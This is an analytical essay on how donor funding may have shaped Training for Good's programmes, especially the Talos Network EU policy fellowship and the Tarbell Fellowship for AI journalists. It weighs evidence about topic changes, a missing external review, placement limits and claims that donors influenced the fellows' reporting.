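Yet TFG's early results depended partly on its funding. The LTFF grant helped pay for months of full-time work at think tanks, while some of the other programmes lasted only days. A programme with paid placements was much more likely to produce visible career changes. By funding the placements, the LTFF may have helped that programme compare well with the others, and so influenced which programmes ran.

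The start of the Tarbell Fellowship is harder to interpret. *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (Cillian Crosson and Training for Good, 2022) invited applications on 2 September, a month before EAIF approved TFG's annual budget. TFG later said it expected most stipends to be between $35,000 and $50,000. Ten stipends in that range would have cost at least $350,000, more than all its earlier known grants combined. Either TFG took a considerable risk on its own idea, or it had some sign that a donor would pay.

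### Tarbell's change of subject

The first call for Tarbell fellows listed global poverty and existential risks as example topics, and TFG added animal welfare in November 2022. By August 2023 the fellowship was for journalists who wanted to cover AI, and TFG described its whole purpose as placing people in careers that reduce risks from advanced AI. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, the page for the 2027–28 edition, still invites only people interested in covering AI.

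The EU fellowship also narrowed its focus, though less sharply. Its first edition covered emerging technologies, "especially AI and cybersecurity", while Training for Good described the second as mainly about AI.

TFG had changed Tarbell's subject before its first recorded grant from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists grants to TFG from several funders, but none from Open Philanthropy before September 2023. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy dictated the change, since it was not yet giving TFG any funding that it could threaten to withdraw.

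The order of events does much less to rule out the possibility that TFG was anticipating what funders wanted. Applicants usually talk to a funder well before it awards a grant, and the Tarbell award came only a month or so after the August advertisement. TFG also needed new funding, because the twelve-month budget that EAIF had funded the previous October was almost over. Open Philanthropy filed the Tarbell award under global catastrophic risks, where a programme on poverty and animal welfare would have been a poor fit. TFG also had evidence that AI work attracted funding, since EAIF was already paying for both fellowships. But EAIF had approved its largest grant while Tarbell still covered the wider range of topics, so at least one major donor had not insisted on AI.

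TFG had other reasons to narrow Tarbell's subject to AI. It already believed in November 2022 that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and it had built the EU fellowship around that belief. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and AI became a major news story. Tarbell depended on newsrooms to host its fellows, so it would have had good reason to follow the news. Its early results are a weaker explanation for the change. By August 2023 Tarbell had placed three fellows at *TIME*, which showed that newsrooms would take its fellows but not that AI was the best subject for them.

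*Talos Network needs your help in 2025* reports growth in applications for the EU fellowship, but most of that growth also came too late to explain the change. It is better evidence that interest in AI careers kept growing after TFG had committed to the change.

The same events may have influenced the donors. The Washington Examiner notes that Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. TFG and its future main donor could therefore have moved in the same direction independently. The best evidence that TFG anticipated donors' preferences would be a programme it wanted but gave up because donors disliked it, and no such case is known.

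### The missing programme and the missing review

The third programme that TFG was developing in November 2022 might have been such a case. TFG never publicly named it. In August 2023 TFG said that it ran two programmes and that a new employee might launch a third "in an entirely new career path", such as European biosecurity policy, British technology policy or information security. The one planned in 2022 apparently never opened, and TFG did not explain why. A donor may have refused to fund it, but TFG may also have lacked staff or changed its mind.

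TFG had also promised an external review in the second half of 2023, which could have shown how good its choices were. TFG said the review would help it decide which programmes to expand or close, and which careers to choose next. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, the plan was to review the EU fellowship in October 2023 and Tarbell in March 2024. TFG would by default give donors the full review and publish as much of it as possible.

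In December 2023 TFG said that the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. It had already decided to double the EU fellowship because early indications were good. No published review is known, and it is unclear whether the reviewers finished. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, found that Talos had published neither a retrospective nor an impact report. Only one of the 17, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full.

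Reliance on one donor may partly explain why so few reviews appear. In the discussion of the audit, a commenter from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote that well-funded organisations had little incentive to commission an independent analysis. The commenter added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. If Open Philanthropy did the same with TFG, TFG would have had less need for a public review. New donors would then have had less information about TFG, which could have made it even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

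### What changed after the split

Talos provides the clearest evidence that reliance on a donor restricted a programme. In its appeal of late 2025, Talos wrote that depending on a single American funder limited what it could achieve in Europe. Some governments and think tanks were sensitive about who paid their fellows, and some had rules that could prevent them from accepting staff funded entirely by one US donor. Talos added that its existing funders could not support certain placements because of institutional constraints, which it did not describe.

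Talos was raising €200,000, which it wanted to reserve for placements in European government institutions. The money would have paid for ten six-month placements. Talos said its narrow funding base was probably the main obstacle to offering new kinds of placement.

But Talos described its evidence as preliminary and said that the source of the money would not decide every case. It named no institution that had turned a fellow away. It was also asking new donors for money at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. Still, the wish for such placements predated this appeal, since Conrad had listed EU institutions among possible hosts a year earlier.

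If Talos was right, its main donor had limited the programme without choosing to, because some hosts did not want fellows paid for in this way. No one had told Talos to avoid governments, and Talos had not avoided them to please anyone.

A second donor, the Future of Life Institute, has since granted the fellowship $129,000, according to its *Talos Network* (2026), enough for about five placements. The institute is American too, so its money may not reassure a European ministry. Talos also lists it among the organisations that host fellows.

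Talos still tried new things while it depended on one main donor. For 2026, it announced a programme for people with at least ten years of experience, a group TFG had hoped to reach with one of its first four pilots.

Tarbell's grants to newsrooms are a good example of selection. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell proposed a pilot that would distribute $500,000 in 2026, so the idea came before the $10 million fund. The money available presumably determined the fund's size.

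### Do donors influence what Tarbell's fellows write?

The Washington Examiner accused Tarbell's donors of paying for reporters who would amplify their concerns about AI. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Its examples included deepfakes, students cheating with AI, the energy used by data centres, and chatbots that might encourage self-harm.

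This is weak evidence of influence. The Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, who might have written about the same topics. Cheating and energy use are also far from the catastrophic risks that most concern these donors. The Examiner acknowledged that some fellows wrote positive stories but said they often wrote negative ones too, as one would expect of most reporters who cover an industry.

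A better test would compare fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes this method for measuring career outcomes, and it could be adapted to journalism. Tarbell turned away hundreds of applicants in its first round, so it should have had many near misses to study.

Crosson replied that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles" (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Abu-Fadel reports that in 2026 Crosson described two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell also asks newsrooms to disclose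 its support.

That disclosure has failed at least once. A Tarbell fellow at NBC wrote about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell. The Examiner mentioned that the article disclosed this connection, but Tani found that NBC had added the disclosure only after OpenAI complained. Readers should have known about the connection from the start, though OpenAI objected to the reporter's funding, not to the reporting. OpenAI also had a stake in the matter, since the story was about its own conduct.

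Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, a company known for its emphasis on safety. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Several fellows had interviewed Hobbhahn, one of Tarbell's small donors. He wrote on Manifund that they were better prepared than most journalists and often asked critical questions about the limitations of the work. His account suggests that fellows are willing to challenge AI safety researchers, though he liked the programme enough to recommend a grant to it.

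The firewalls protect individual stories, but Tarbell chooses its subject before any fellow starts writing. In the 2025 appeal, it told donors that too few journalists took the large-scale risks of AI seriously. It wanted more reporting on whether AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments, on their lobbying, and on incidents that might be early warnings of greater danger. Even when an editor fully controls every article, the newsroom can still publish more on these subjects than it would have without Tarbell's money.

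Tarbell's own publication, *Transformer*, is more open about its perspective. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that AI may soon reshape society and could pose serious risks, and that it covers AI with this in mind. Coefficient Giving is its main funder. *Transformer* says that funders neither choose nor review its stories, and it promises to disclose the relationship when it writes about them.

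Tarbell has given up money on principle. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 in donations because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm. That matches the total of six small gifts that Manifund still lists in its Trace database. But it was only about 0.1% of Tarbell's recorded income, and refusing money from Coefficient Giving would cost it far more.
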